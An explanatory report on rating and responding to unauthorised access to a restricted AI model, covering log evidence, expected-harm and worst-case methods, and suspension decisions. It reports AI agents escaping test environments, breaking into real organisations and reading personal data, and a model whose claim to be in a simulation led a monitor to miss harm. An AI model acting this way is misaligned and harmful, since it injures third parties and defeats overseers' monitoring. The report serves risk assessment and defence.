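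When the access came through a vendor's environment, the developer and the vendor each hold part of the evidence. The developer may see the prompts sent under the vendor's account, but only the vendor can tell which employee was logged in and from where. Each company may have deleted part of its records before the other asks for them. The developer may also know little about the people involved. On the feedback platforms, outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic conceded that many of them could not have screened out even less skilled biological attackers.

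**Zero data retention** means the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because their prompts contain confidential information. Automated filters can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators who later learn of a stolen key have no conversations to read.

**Harmless-looking requests** can hide misuse from a search even when the logs are complete. A programmer might ask why a program crashes, then ask for a short test that reproduces the crash, then ask for the test to work more reliably. Each request is normal in software maintenance, but together they can take someone much of the way to an exploit. A reviewer who reads the requests separately could miss this, and even one who reads them together may not be able to tell whether they came from an attacker or a defender.

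Automated reviewers can also miss harmful activity if they accept a false account of it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It found that they would have missed an incident in which its Mythos 5 model uploaded malicious software to a public site. The model had repeatedly written that it was working in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that there was no real harm. An intruder could try something similar by describing an attack as an authorised test.

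**Harm can be delayed** for months after the misuse. An investigation that ends in May can't find the victim of an attack that happens in October. The victim's own investigators may have no reason to suspect a model that someone used six months earlier, and the relevant logs may be gone.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has designed a service meant to give customers the privacy of zero retention while still letting Anthropic look for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic had therefore introduced a 30-day retention period with its Fable 5 model, but many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms.

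Under the new arrangement, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any warning directly to the customer, whose staff investigate it, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations.

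The design has an advantage when someone steals a key, because the customer is best placed to say whether its staff sent a suspicious request. It is weaker when the customer's staff are responsible for the misuse, since the warning goes to their employer. An intruder who has taken over the customer's cloud account might also be able to delete the records, depending on how the customer has protected them. Anthropic doesn't explain whether its systems can connect warnings from different customers, which they would need to do to catch someone spreading an attack across keys stolen from several companies.

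Anthropic planned to introduce the service in phases from autumn 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. If a key was stolen from one of those customers during that period, investigators might have less evidence than under the 30-day rule.

The service would probably have made little difference in April, because the group came in through a contractor's environment rather than a customer's account.

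### The intruders' own account

Most of the public evidence about how the April group used Mythos Preview is still what the group's own source told Bloomberg. The live demonstration supports the claim that the group had access, but not the claim that its use was harmless, because someone who had used the model to write an exploit could have given the same demonstration.

The group's avoidance of hacking prompts is ambiguous, because people planning harm would also want to escape notice. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much it should count. Suppose that 95% of harmless hobbyists and 60% of people with bad intentions would avoid hacking prompts for the first two weeks. An assessor who initially put the chance of bad intentions at 10% would then lower it to about 6.6% on learning that the group had avoided them. If people with bad intentions were just as likely as hobbyists to avoid these prompts,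 the estimate would stay at 10%.

A search of the logs that finds no malicious use is less reassuring when the group chose its prompts to escape notice. Such a group has some idea of what the developer looks for and would probably have disguised any malicious use. An assessor should therefore assume a lower probability of detection than for people who didn't think anyone was watching.

A better argument in the group's favour is that the source showed the access to a journalist, which was likely to end it. Somebody planning a profitable attack would have had good reason to stay quiet, so the source is less likely to have meant harm. This is weaker evidence about the other members, who may not have known that the source was talking to a reporter or may have wanted different things from the model.

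None of this is evidence about other people who may have had access. The source chose to come forward, which a foreign intelligence service using the same route would not have done. Bloomberg could have received the same account whether the Discord group was the only one with access or one of five.

*Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying that Anthropic can "log and track model use", which should have made it possible to stop unauthorised access, especially with so few approved users. Yet it was a reporter who brought the access to light, so Anthropic's routine monitoring seems to have had a fairly low chance of noticing a quiet intruder in April. A search after the reporter's tip could do much better, because investigators would know which model, vendor and dates to look at.

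### How long discovery can take

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and carried out that month's break-in at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

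AI agents caused these incidents, not intruders. Anthropic had told the models to attack fictional targets on a closed network, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet. The incidents are still relevant to unauthorised access because they show that activity can go unnoticed even when it is fully recorded. Anthropic had transcripts of everything the models did, but it went about three months without noticing the first incident, then found all three almost as soon as it looked.

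Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had detected the break-in, so a lack of complaints from victims is weak evidence that no harm has occurred.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic in September that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs can show a connection to an outside system even when the transcript looks innocent.

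Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the three incidents, which involved only six runs, about one in every 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 98.7% chance of including none of them. The rule of three would then have put the rate of such runs below 1%, which was true, but the sample would not have revealed that the models had broken into three organisations' systems.

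Anthropic's July search also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the company found a set that the search had left out. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model found a password in a file, used it to gain administrator access and read one person's personal information. Anthropic discovered the break-in about seven months after it happened. The July search had caught three of the four incidents now known, so it probably had no better than about a 75% chance of detecting such an incident.

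Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

It is encouraging that the search found all four incidents again, but four cases are too few to show how reliable it is. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The investigators also knew what these four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than an unknown incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. Finding no malicious use after an intrusion at a smaller company may therefore deserve less weight.

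OpenAI has also had delays. In June 2026, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and the company did not learn of it until August. Again, the cause was AI agents rather than intruders. In the Hugging Face case, according to Casar's summary of OpenAI's report, an internal team saw the models communicating without permission as early as late May, but nobody escalated it. Having someone read a log may not be enough if that person doesn't recognise what it means or has no clear duty to report it.

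A human intruder could be harder to find than these agents, because a human might hide evidence of their actions, which Anthropic reports Claude never tried to do. Detection also depends on how long a company keeps its logs. If Anthropic had kept its test transcripts for only 30 days, the period it introduced for customers' use of Fable 5, it would have deleted the April transcripts before anyone thought to look.

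## Rating the severity of harm that has not happened

After examining access, capability, uplift and the logs, an assessor has to turn the findings into a rating that other people can act on. When there are no known losses to add up, they have to base the rating on what could happen.

### Expected harm

One approach is to estimate how much harm the access adds on average. The assessor lists the kinds of intruder who might have got in and multiplies four figures for each: the chance that they have access, the chance that they then attempt harm, the uplift in their chance of success and the damage if they succeed. The total is

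added expected harm = Σ (access × attempt × uplift × damage),

where Σ means adding up the results for all kinds of intruder. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Intruder | Chance of access | Chance of an attempt | Uplift | Damage | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 | $1 million | $450 |
| Criminal group | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.10 | $50 million | $225,000 |
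| State service | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.10 | $1 billion | $500,000 |

The total is about $725,000. The hobbyist is by far the most likely intruder but contributes less than 0.1% of it, while the state service contributes more than two-thirds.

If one percentage point of access moves from the hobbyist to the state service, their chances become 89% and 2%. The hobbyist's share falls by $5, the state service's doubles to $1 million, and the total rises to about $1.23 million. The total therefore depends mostly on the least certain input, since a foreign intelligence service would try to leave no trace and few assessors could say whether the chance that it got in was 1% or 2%.

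The chances of access add up to 100% here because the example assumes a single intruder. In the April case, a state service could have got in as well as the Discord group. If the assessor is certain that hobbyists had access, gives a state service a 2% chance and keeps the criminal group at 9%, the total is again about $1.23 million. Learning that hobbyists got in does little to lower the estimate unless it also makes other intruders less likely.

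The chance of an attempt should already take account of any search of the logs and its detection probability.

The formula leaves out some ways in which a model can add harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a fuller version, which multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the result without AI from the result with it. Suppose a criminal group would normally attack ten companies, with a 50% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. Its expected damage is $5 million. With the model, it attacks 20 companies and succeeds 65% of the time, which raises the expected damage by $8 million to $13 million. Counting only the better chance of success against the original ten companies would give an increase of $1.5 million. The fuller version matters most for capable groups, which may use a model mainly to attack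 more targets.

### A published model of AI-enabled cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), from SaferAI and other organisations, make a similar calculation for cyber attacks in general in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success.

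The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each attack into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. Estimate the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI, from past incidents, published data and expert review.
4. Choose tests that indicate how capable an AI model is. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
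5. Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given test task.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each figure from an expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times, which produces a spread of possible totals.

In these scenarios an attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. Ten stages that each succeed 90% of the time give a 35% chance of completing the attack. If a model raises each stage to 95%, the chance becomes 60%. A small error in the estimate for every stage can change the result just as much.

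For the fifth step, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each figure, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set. A single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, required about 50 such estimates from each person.

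That was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its uplift estimates for implausible values.

The results suggest that the best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others.

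Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. To see how that can happen, take the formula they use for the average of an uncertain quantity:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose an estimator expects an attack without AI to cause between $0 and $20 million in damage, with a best guess of $1 million, which gives an average of $4 million. For attackers with AI, the estimator doubles the best guess to $2 million but lowers the maximum to $4 million. The average falls to $2 million, even though the estimator thinks the typical attack has become worse. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI makes such attackers less dangerous.

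Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, so it shows how much the results depend on who makes the estimates. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, an estimator who halves the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage per attack gets a total one-eighth as large. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by a factor of ten or more. The other eight scenarios rely on the simulated experts alone, so their totals may be too low.

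Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, while *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the method's results as actionable. The more cautious view is the better guide for now, because the numbers come from a small group of experts and a largely untested substitute for experts. The numbers also predate Mythos Preview, and the method doesn't model how defenders might respond.

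The work is still useful for rating unauthorised access because it shows how to include access in the calculation. The nine scenarios assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this factor out because people can often bypass the safeguards on models sold to the public. For a restricted model, the probability is normally low, but a leak raises it to 100% for whoever gained access. An assessor would still have to adjust for the level of access and any usage limits.

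A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, questions whether breaking the problem into parts helps at all. The commenter expects that asking experts directly how much damage a model would do each year would give better estimates, especially when the experts know more about the model than its test scores. The commenter also argues that Mythos Preview's scores reveal little about its potential impact. This is a reasonable criticism of using two benchmarks to estimate everything from the number of attackers to the size of a ransom. But if two experts give totals of $1 million and $100 million, the totals alone don't show whether they disagree about the model, the attackers or the victims. An assessor with enough time could ask for both kinds of estimate and look into any large gap between them.

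### The reasonable worst case

Instead of an average, some assessors start from the reasonable worst case, which is the most serious outcome that is plausible given the known facts. British officials use this idea to compare national emergencies. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* explains that such a scenario excludes extreme or implausible variations of a hazard and isn't a prediction of what is most likely to happen. Officials then score its likelihood and its impact separately, each from 1 to 5.

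Without a common standard, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The document's standard is a "challenging yet plausible" scenario supported by sources such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent.

For hacking, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests looking at past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread through company networks worldwide in 2017. The paper also recommends stating which skills, tools and resources an attack would require. Stating these helps an assessor notice when a scenario depends on something the intruders probably didn't have.

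An assessor could build a reasonable worst case for the April incident by starting with what is known about the access. The group was able to prompt the model for at least two weeks, and no public evidence suggests that the group held the weights. The assessor could then turn to the tests, in which Mythos Preview wrote exploits for recently fixed flaws and sometimes took over a small, undefended network. The group's other members and their intentions are largely unknown, and anyone can pass on what a model has written.

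Together these facts allow the following scenario. One member uses the model to write several exploits and gives them to a criminal group. The criminals break into dozens of small organisations, including a few clinics, that haven't installed the latest updates, and demand ransoms. The losses run to tens of millions of dollars, and some patients get treatment too late. Nobody has reported any of this, but people or the model have been able to carry out each step.

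The worst imaginable case has no such limits. Someone could suppose that a hostile government copied the weights in April and will use them to black out the United States. There is no public evidence of such a theft, and the blackout would be far beyond anything hackers have achieved. *Threat Modeling*, a page by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, summarises a report on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. The report considers an attack that would leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, which is 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyber attack on a grid.

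An AI-written worm is one scenario that falls between these two. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and NotPetya is a precedent. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about worms that damage data. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple if the ability to write elite exploits were widely available. That condition doesn't hold when one small group has an account. Someone in the group would also need a motive to destroy data, which brings in less money than a ransom. A worm would become a reasonable worst case for April if investigators found that the access had spread to a group with a history of such attacks.

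Biological misuse needs its own scenario. If the contractors in Anthropic's August report were the Discord group, they had two weeks of access without the biological filters. In that case, the worst plausible result depends heavily on whether anyone involved had laboratory training, which investigators could find out by identifying the group's members.

Different organisations can also reasonably disagree about what counts as plausible. According to The Record, the UK's national risk register lists total failure of the electricity network as the worst case for a cyber attack on it. The article cites a 2019 blackout in South America as an example, which shows that such a failure can happen but not that hackers can cause it. A government planning for every possible attacker over several years has good reason to include total failure, while an assessor looking at two weeks of access by one group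 has more facts with which to rule it out.

The method's weakness is that its result depends on the probability cut-off. In the invented example, the access adds a 0.45% chance that a criminal group causes $50 million of damage and a 0.05% chance that a state service causes $1 billion. An assessor who disregards anything less likely than 0.1% would put the reasonable worst case at $50 million, but a cut-off of 0.01% would raise it to $1 billion. If the state service's chance of access is 2% instead of 1%, the probability of its attack rises to 0.1%, and either cut-off would give $1 billion. The result can therefore depend on the same uncertain input as expected harm does, unless the assessor has a firmer reason to leave the state service out.

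### Scoring systems for cyber incidents

Governments already have ways to rate incidents, although they designed them for other purposes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list eight attributes that the agency analyses. Functional Impact, Information Impact and Recoverability mostly concern damage already done, but the list also includes Observed Activity, Actor Characterization and Potential Impact, so the system can give some weight to harm that has not happened.

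*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains that the NCISS score is a weighted average from 0 to 100, which determines the incident's priority level. US-CERT's online *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets organisations choose their own values, though US-CERT warns that its real settings differ from the demo's.

For the April case, most attributes would probably score low. Nobody has reported an interruption of Anthropic's services, the activity was in a contractor's environment, and Anthropic could end the access by closing accounts. Potential Impact could score high. Suppose it scores 100, the other seven attributes score 10 each, and all eight have equal weight. The result is

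(100 + 7 × 10) ÷ 8 = 21.

Giving Potential Impact three times the weight of each of the other attributes raises the score to 37. An average suits an incident whose effects appear in several places, but it dilutes Potential Impact, which matters most when access to a powerful model has caused no known damage.

The analogy also fails because the harm would fall on someone else. If a criminal used an exploit from Mythos Preview against a hospital, the attack would disrupt the hospital's functions, not Anthropic's. CISA might rate the attack as a separate incident with a high Functional Impact for the hospital, and the score for the original access could stay the same. An assessor who borrows the system should therefore apply the impact attributes to possible victims and report Potential Impact separately from the average.

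The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre rates only losses that have occurred. It scores an event by its total financial damage and by the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000, according to IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The April access would have no known losses to score. The scale is useful for people who need to know what an attack cost, but it can't help someone who has to decide what to do before any loss appears.

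### The data-breach tests

Privacy law offers a closer comparison, because a company that loses control of personal data often has no evidence that anyone has misused it. The US health department's *Breach Notification Rule* treats an improper use or disclosure of health data as a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the information has been compromised. The organisation therefore can't rely on a lack of evidence of misuse.

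The insurer MagMutual's *Regulation of Medicine* lists four factors that the assessment must cover at a minimum: the nature and extent of the information, who received or used it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

An earlier version of the rule based notification on whether there was a significant risk of harm. According to the law firm Verrill's *Benefits Law Update*, regulators replaced this test because it seemed to have set a higher threshold for notification than they intended, or left more "wiggle room". A developer that rates its own incident has a similar interest in deciding that the risk isn't significant.

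If the four factors are applied by analogy to April, Anthropic could not have shown a low probability of misuse on the public evidence. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release, the group's members were mostly unknown, and they had used the model rather than merely having had the chance to. Ending the access could reduce the risk, but the group could keep what the model had written. The April group would therefore also not fit an exception in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) for cases where the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information.

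The analogy with medical records fails because a patient loses some privacy as soon as a stranger reads their record, whereas a stranger's prompts to a model harm nobody else until someone acts on an answer. If access itself counted as the compromise, the developer would have almost no way to show a low probability of compromise, even if the intruder had only asked for a poem. The test would be more useful if "misuse" replaced "compromise", because the developer could then sometimes rebut the presumption with good logs.

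The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses two levels of risk to decide who must be told about a personal data breach. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), an organisation weighs how severe the possible effects on individuals would be and how likely they are. According to the section *Factors to consider when assessing risk*, it must notify the authority unless a risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely, and must tell the people affected if a high risk is likely.

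In April, an outside assessor could hardly have called a risk unlikely, because nobody had published a search of the prompts. There was a weaker case for calling a high risk likely, since the only known users said they were building websites. By analogy, Anthropic would have told an authority but perhaps nobody else. AI law has its own thresholds for when a report is required.

The GDPR test is based on the assumption that the organisation can usually identify and warn the people whose data it has lost. Anthropic couldn't have listed the people an unknown exploit might harm. It could have warned the makers of software the group had asked about, but only if it could identify that software from the logs.

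One part of the European approach transfers well. The European Data Protection Board, quoted in Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB’s final guidelines*, says a company should not wait for "a detailed forensic examination" before judging the risk. The company can make a first judgement within days and send the authority more information as it learns more. A severity rating for unauthorised access could be updated in the same way, with each version carrying a date and a note of the facts that would change it.

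### Which rule should decide

The people who use these methods want different things from a rating. Expected harm is the natural choice for someone deciding how much to spend on precautions, because it measures damage in the same unit as their cost. Murray and colleagues also argue that regulators could agree more easily on limits to expected harm than on limits to what a model can do.

But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the damage from attacks probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters make up much of the total, and that an average hides them. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. In the invented example, the access adds a 0.5% chance of at least $50 million in damage and a 0.05% chance of $1 billion. A hospital regulator could do more with those two figures than with the average of $725,000, a loss that none of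 the three intruders would cause.

A reasonable worst case helps people decide what to prepare for, and an assessor can describe it before having any figures for its likelihood. That description alone is not enough to judge how much preparation is worth paying for. If assessors use the same alarming scenario for every incident with a capable model, officials will have no way to choose between incidents and may start to ignore the warnings.

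Some developers have set numerical limits in advance, but these measure different things. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. The AI company Magic sets its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. An assessor could use xAI's figure to mark the top of a severity scale, but would need to estimate how many more attacks the lower cost would bring before using Magic's figure that way.

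A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever says the danger is small. If serious harm is plausible and the facts are missing, the developer acts as though the harm will happen until someone shows otherwise. The US health-data rule works this way. The case for a precautionary rule is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and the precaution causes little disruption, such as suspending a contractor's keys for a day.

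Precautions can also do harm. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers to comply with the US directive of June 2026 on foreign nationals, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders were losing some of their best tools while America's adversaries advanced.

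The government had some reason for concern. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that month that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during authorised testing. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment to the Associated Press. Warner's claim is evidence that the model was dangerous, but it isn't enough to judge whether the directive was wise. If other models could find many of the same flaws, the directive hurt defenders more than attackers. Caution could justify either turning the models off to prevent misuse or keeping them on to fix flaws, so applying a precautionary rule requires some estimate of how large and how likely each danger is.

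Critics can object that such estimates are falsely precise. The invented example totals exactly $725,450, but a real assessor would not know any of the inputs that accurately. A minister who reads such a number in a report may mistake it for a measurement, and the next summary may leave out the doubts about it. The tenfold disagreement over a common type of ransomware attack suggests that estimates for a new model and unknown intruders would be even less reliable.

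People who refuse to give numbers still make estimates. A manager who decides against warning hospitals has judged that the danger doesn't justify the cost and alarm of a warning. If the manager never states how likely or how severe the harm would be, nobody can check the judgement or notice that a colleague assumed something different. Murray and colleagues favour publishing uncertain figures partly because experts can then find exactly where they disagree.

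This is a good argument for writing down the inputs, but not for relying on a single total. Suppose the assessor puts the chance that a state service has access between 0.1% and 5%. With the other figures nearly unchanged, the expected harm ranges from about $275,000 to $2.7 million, and an honest report would give that range.

The assessor can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose an outside investigation would cost $2 million and prevent all of the expected harm, which is a generous assumption. It would be worth the money if the chance that a state service had access was above about 3.5%. Experts who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree that the chance is well above or well below 3.5%.

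## How the assessment changes the response

A developer can start responding to unauthorised access before it has a severity rating, because some steps cause so little disruption that they make sense under almost any estimate of the harm. The rating matters for steps that are disruptive or hard to undo, such as switching a model off for everyone.

### Steps that make sense under almost any rating

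The developer should preserve the logs, revoke the exposed access, replace any credentials the intruders may have seen, and check whether they could reach other models. Suppose cutting off one contractor delays $5,000 worth of work. If the expected harm is $725,000, as in the invented example of three possible intruders, cutting off the contractor is worthwhile if it prevents 0.7% of that harm. If the harm built up evenly over 14 days of access, each extra day would add about $52,000.

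Preserving logs is urgent because companies often delete them on a schedule. When the access came through a contractor, the developer also needs the contractor's records, but it may have no contractual right to them. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a lawyers' guide to incidents involving AI models, advises companies to write duties to cooperate into their contracts and to rehearse their response.

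Delaying revocation is too risky with a restricted model, because another hour of prompting might produce a working exploit that nobody can take back. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone to learn who they are and what they want. A developer that wants to keep watching for the same reason could quietly switch the account to a much weaker model.

Ending the access also doesn't fix whatever made it possible. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, separates containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which fixes the cause. In the April case, Fortune (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group guessed the location of Mythos Preview using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Cancelling the contractor's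 login would have ended access through that login, but if Anthropic's other unreleased models had similarly predictable addresses, another contractor's login might have opened the same route. The group's claim that it could reach other unreleased models made this worth checking at once.

### Choosing among the costlier steps

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of "deployment corrections" that a developer can combine. The developer can block certain users or admit only approved ones, limit how much people use the model, remove features or filter answers, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and keeps the lower limit for several months while it adds other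 protections.

A later framework, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), takes the same approach and adds that developers need to set thresholds for using these measures and keep continuous logs. For unauthorised access, the threshold might require the developer to suspend any version without filters within an hour of learning that an outsider has used it. Deciding this in advance means staff don't have to argue about lost revenue during an incident.

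The intruder's access level determines which corrections can work. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models the developer still controls. If a copy has been stolen, the remaining options are mostly ways to protect possible victims, such as warning them or repairing their software sooner.

The severity of the possible harm affects how much disruption and expense are reasonable, and its reversibility affects how long the developer can wait for better evidence. If an intruder could cause irreversible harm within hours, a short suspension may be worthwhile even when the evidence is weak, since the developer can restore the service the next day. A public warning is harder to reverse. A developer that wrongly names a hospital group as a likely target causes alarm and may draw other attackers' attention to the hospitals. Calling in the government brings investigators and intelligence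 that the developer lacks, but officials may then impose measures that the developer would not have chosen.

The table applies these considerations to four situations. All four also call for the inexpensive steps.

| Situation | Further response | Reason to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists briefly prompt the model with safeguards on | Interview them, ask what they saved and search their prompts | They worked on an exploit or shared the access |
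| A reseller sells access to strangers | Lower usage limits, make all customers sign in again, and alert police and other developers | The reseller keeps finding new keys |
| Outsiders use a version with safeguards off | Suspend that version, review its answers, and warn the makers of any software the outsiders asked about | They asked about weapons, or part of the log is missing |
| Someone has copied the weights | Call in government, warn likely targets, speed up software repairs and give defenders more access | The thief can run the model or has passed it on |

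A reseller can move its buyers to another customer's account, so measures that cover all accounts make more sense for resold access than for a group of hobbyists. Lowering usage limits also inconveniences honest customers, but much less than a shutdown does.

When someone has copied the weights, suspending the developer's service may even make things worse, because the thief can keep using the copy while defenders lose the tool they were using to find flaws. The developer might do better to give more software makers access to the model, as long as it can vet them and the theft didn't happen through the programme that provides this access.

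### When a suspension pays

A suspension is worth its cost, on an expected-harm basis, if

share of harm removed × expected harm > cost of the suspension.

In the invented example, a suspension that halves the $725,000 expected harm prevents $362,500 of it, so the suspension is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

The cost includes defensive work lost. Suppose that refunds and customers' delays cost $120,000, which alone would leave the suspension well worth making. But some of these customers were using the model to find flaws. If the suspension delays the repair of ten flaws, and for each one raises by 0.5% the chance of an attack that costs $5 million, the added expected damage is

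10 × 0.005 × $5 million = $250,000.

The total cost is now $370,000, and the suspension no longer pays.

The "half" must also count only the harm that the suspension prevents beyond what cheaper steps would prevent. If revoking the intruders' login alone would prevent 45% of the harm, a suspension that brings the total to 50% adds only five percentage points, worth $36,250. Crediting the suspension with all 50% would overstate its value tenfold.

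A developer can make the same comparison for different lengths of suspension. Suppose a three-day suspension, long enough to replace all credentials, would prevent 40% of the harm, and a ten-day suspension would prevent 50%. The last seven days would then prevent another $72,500 of harm, or about $10,400 a day. If each of those days costs more than that, the developer should restore the model after three days.

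Small changes in the estimates can reverse these results. The suspension would justify its $370,000 cost if the expected harm were $740,000 instead of $725,000. In the example, raising the chance that a state service has access from 1% to 1.03% is enough to make that difference, and no assessor could tell those two figures apart. When the cost and benefit are this close, the calculation is more useful for finding a cheaper version of the measure than for deciding whether to take it.

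A worst-case rule could lead to a different decision. Suppose the developer takes any step it can afford that makes a plausible $1 billion attack less likely. It would then choose the suspension at a cost of $370,000 or $1 million. But it would also choose the suspension at a cost of $100 million, if it could afford that, even though halving the 0.05% chance of the attack reduces expected harm by only $250,000.

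Suspension has its own worst case, such as an attack on a chain of hospitals through a flaw that defenders would have repaired without the suspension. So this rule, like the precautionary one, still needs some estimate of likelihood.

### Reactions in April 2026

Anthropic's public response to the April access was narrow. It announced an investigation. It later reported that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services agency (Cal OES). There appears to be no public report that Anthropic suspended Mythos Preview for its approved users, and Project Glasswing kept growing over the following weeks.

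This choice looks reasonable if the intruders were hobbyists who could only send prompts. If they had the model without its biological filters, as the contractors in Anthropic's August report did, the choice is harder to judge. Cal OES doesn't explain how Anthropic ruled out other access problems, which matters because of the group's claim about unreleased models.

Few other bodies responded publicly to the access itself, but Cal OES did in its bulletin. AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian cyber emergency response team, wrote on 24 April that the reported access raised new questions about how safely companies were distributing powerful AI security tools.

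Regulators and central banks were mostly reacting to what Mythos could do, and several had started before anyone reported the unauthorised access. The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026) appeared on 20 April, the day before Bloomberg's story about the access. It reports that the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had already responded to the model, and that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, had warned that no framework existed to govern it. Both this article and Reuters' *Regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for banking risks* (2026) report that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates markets, said on 20 April that it was monitoring developments with other regulators.

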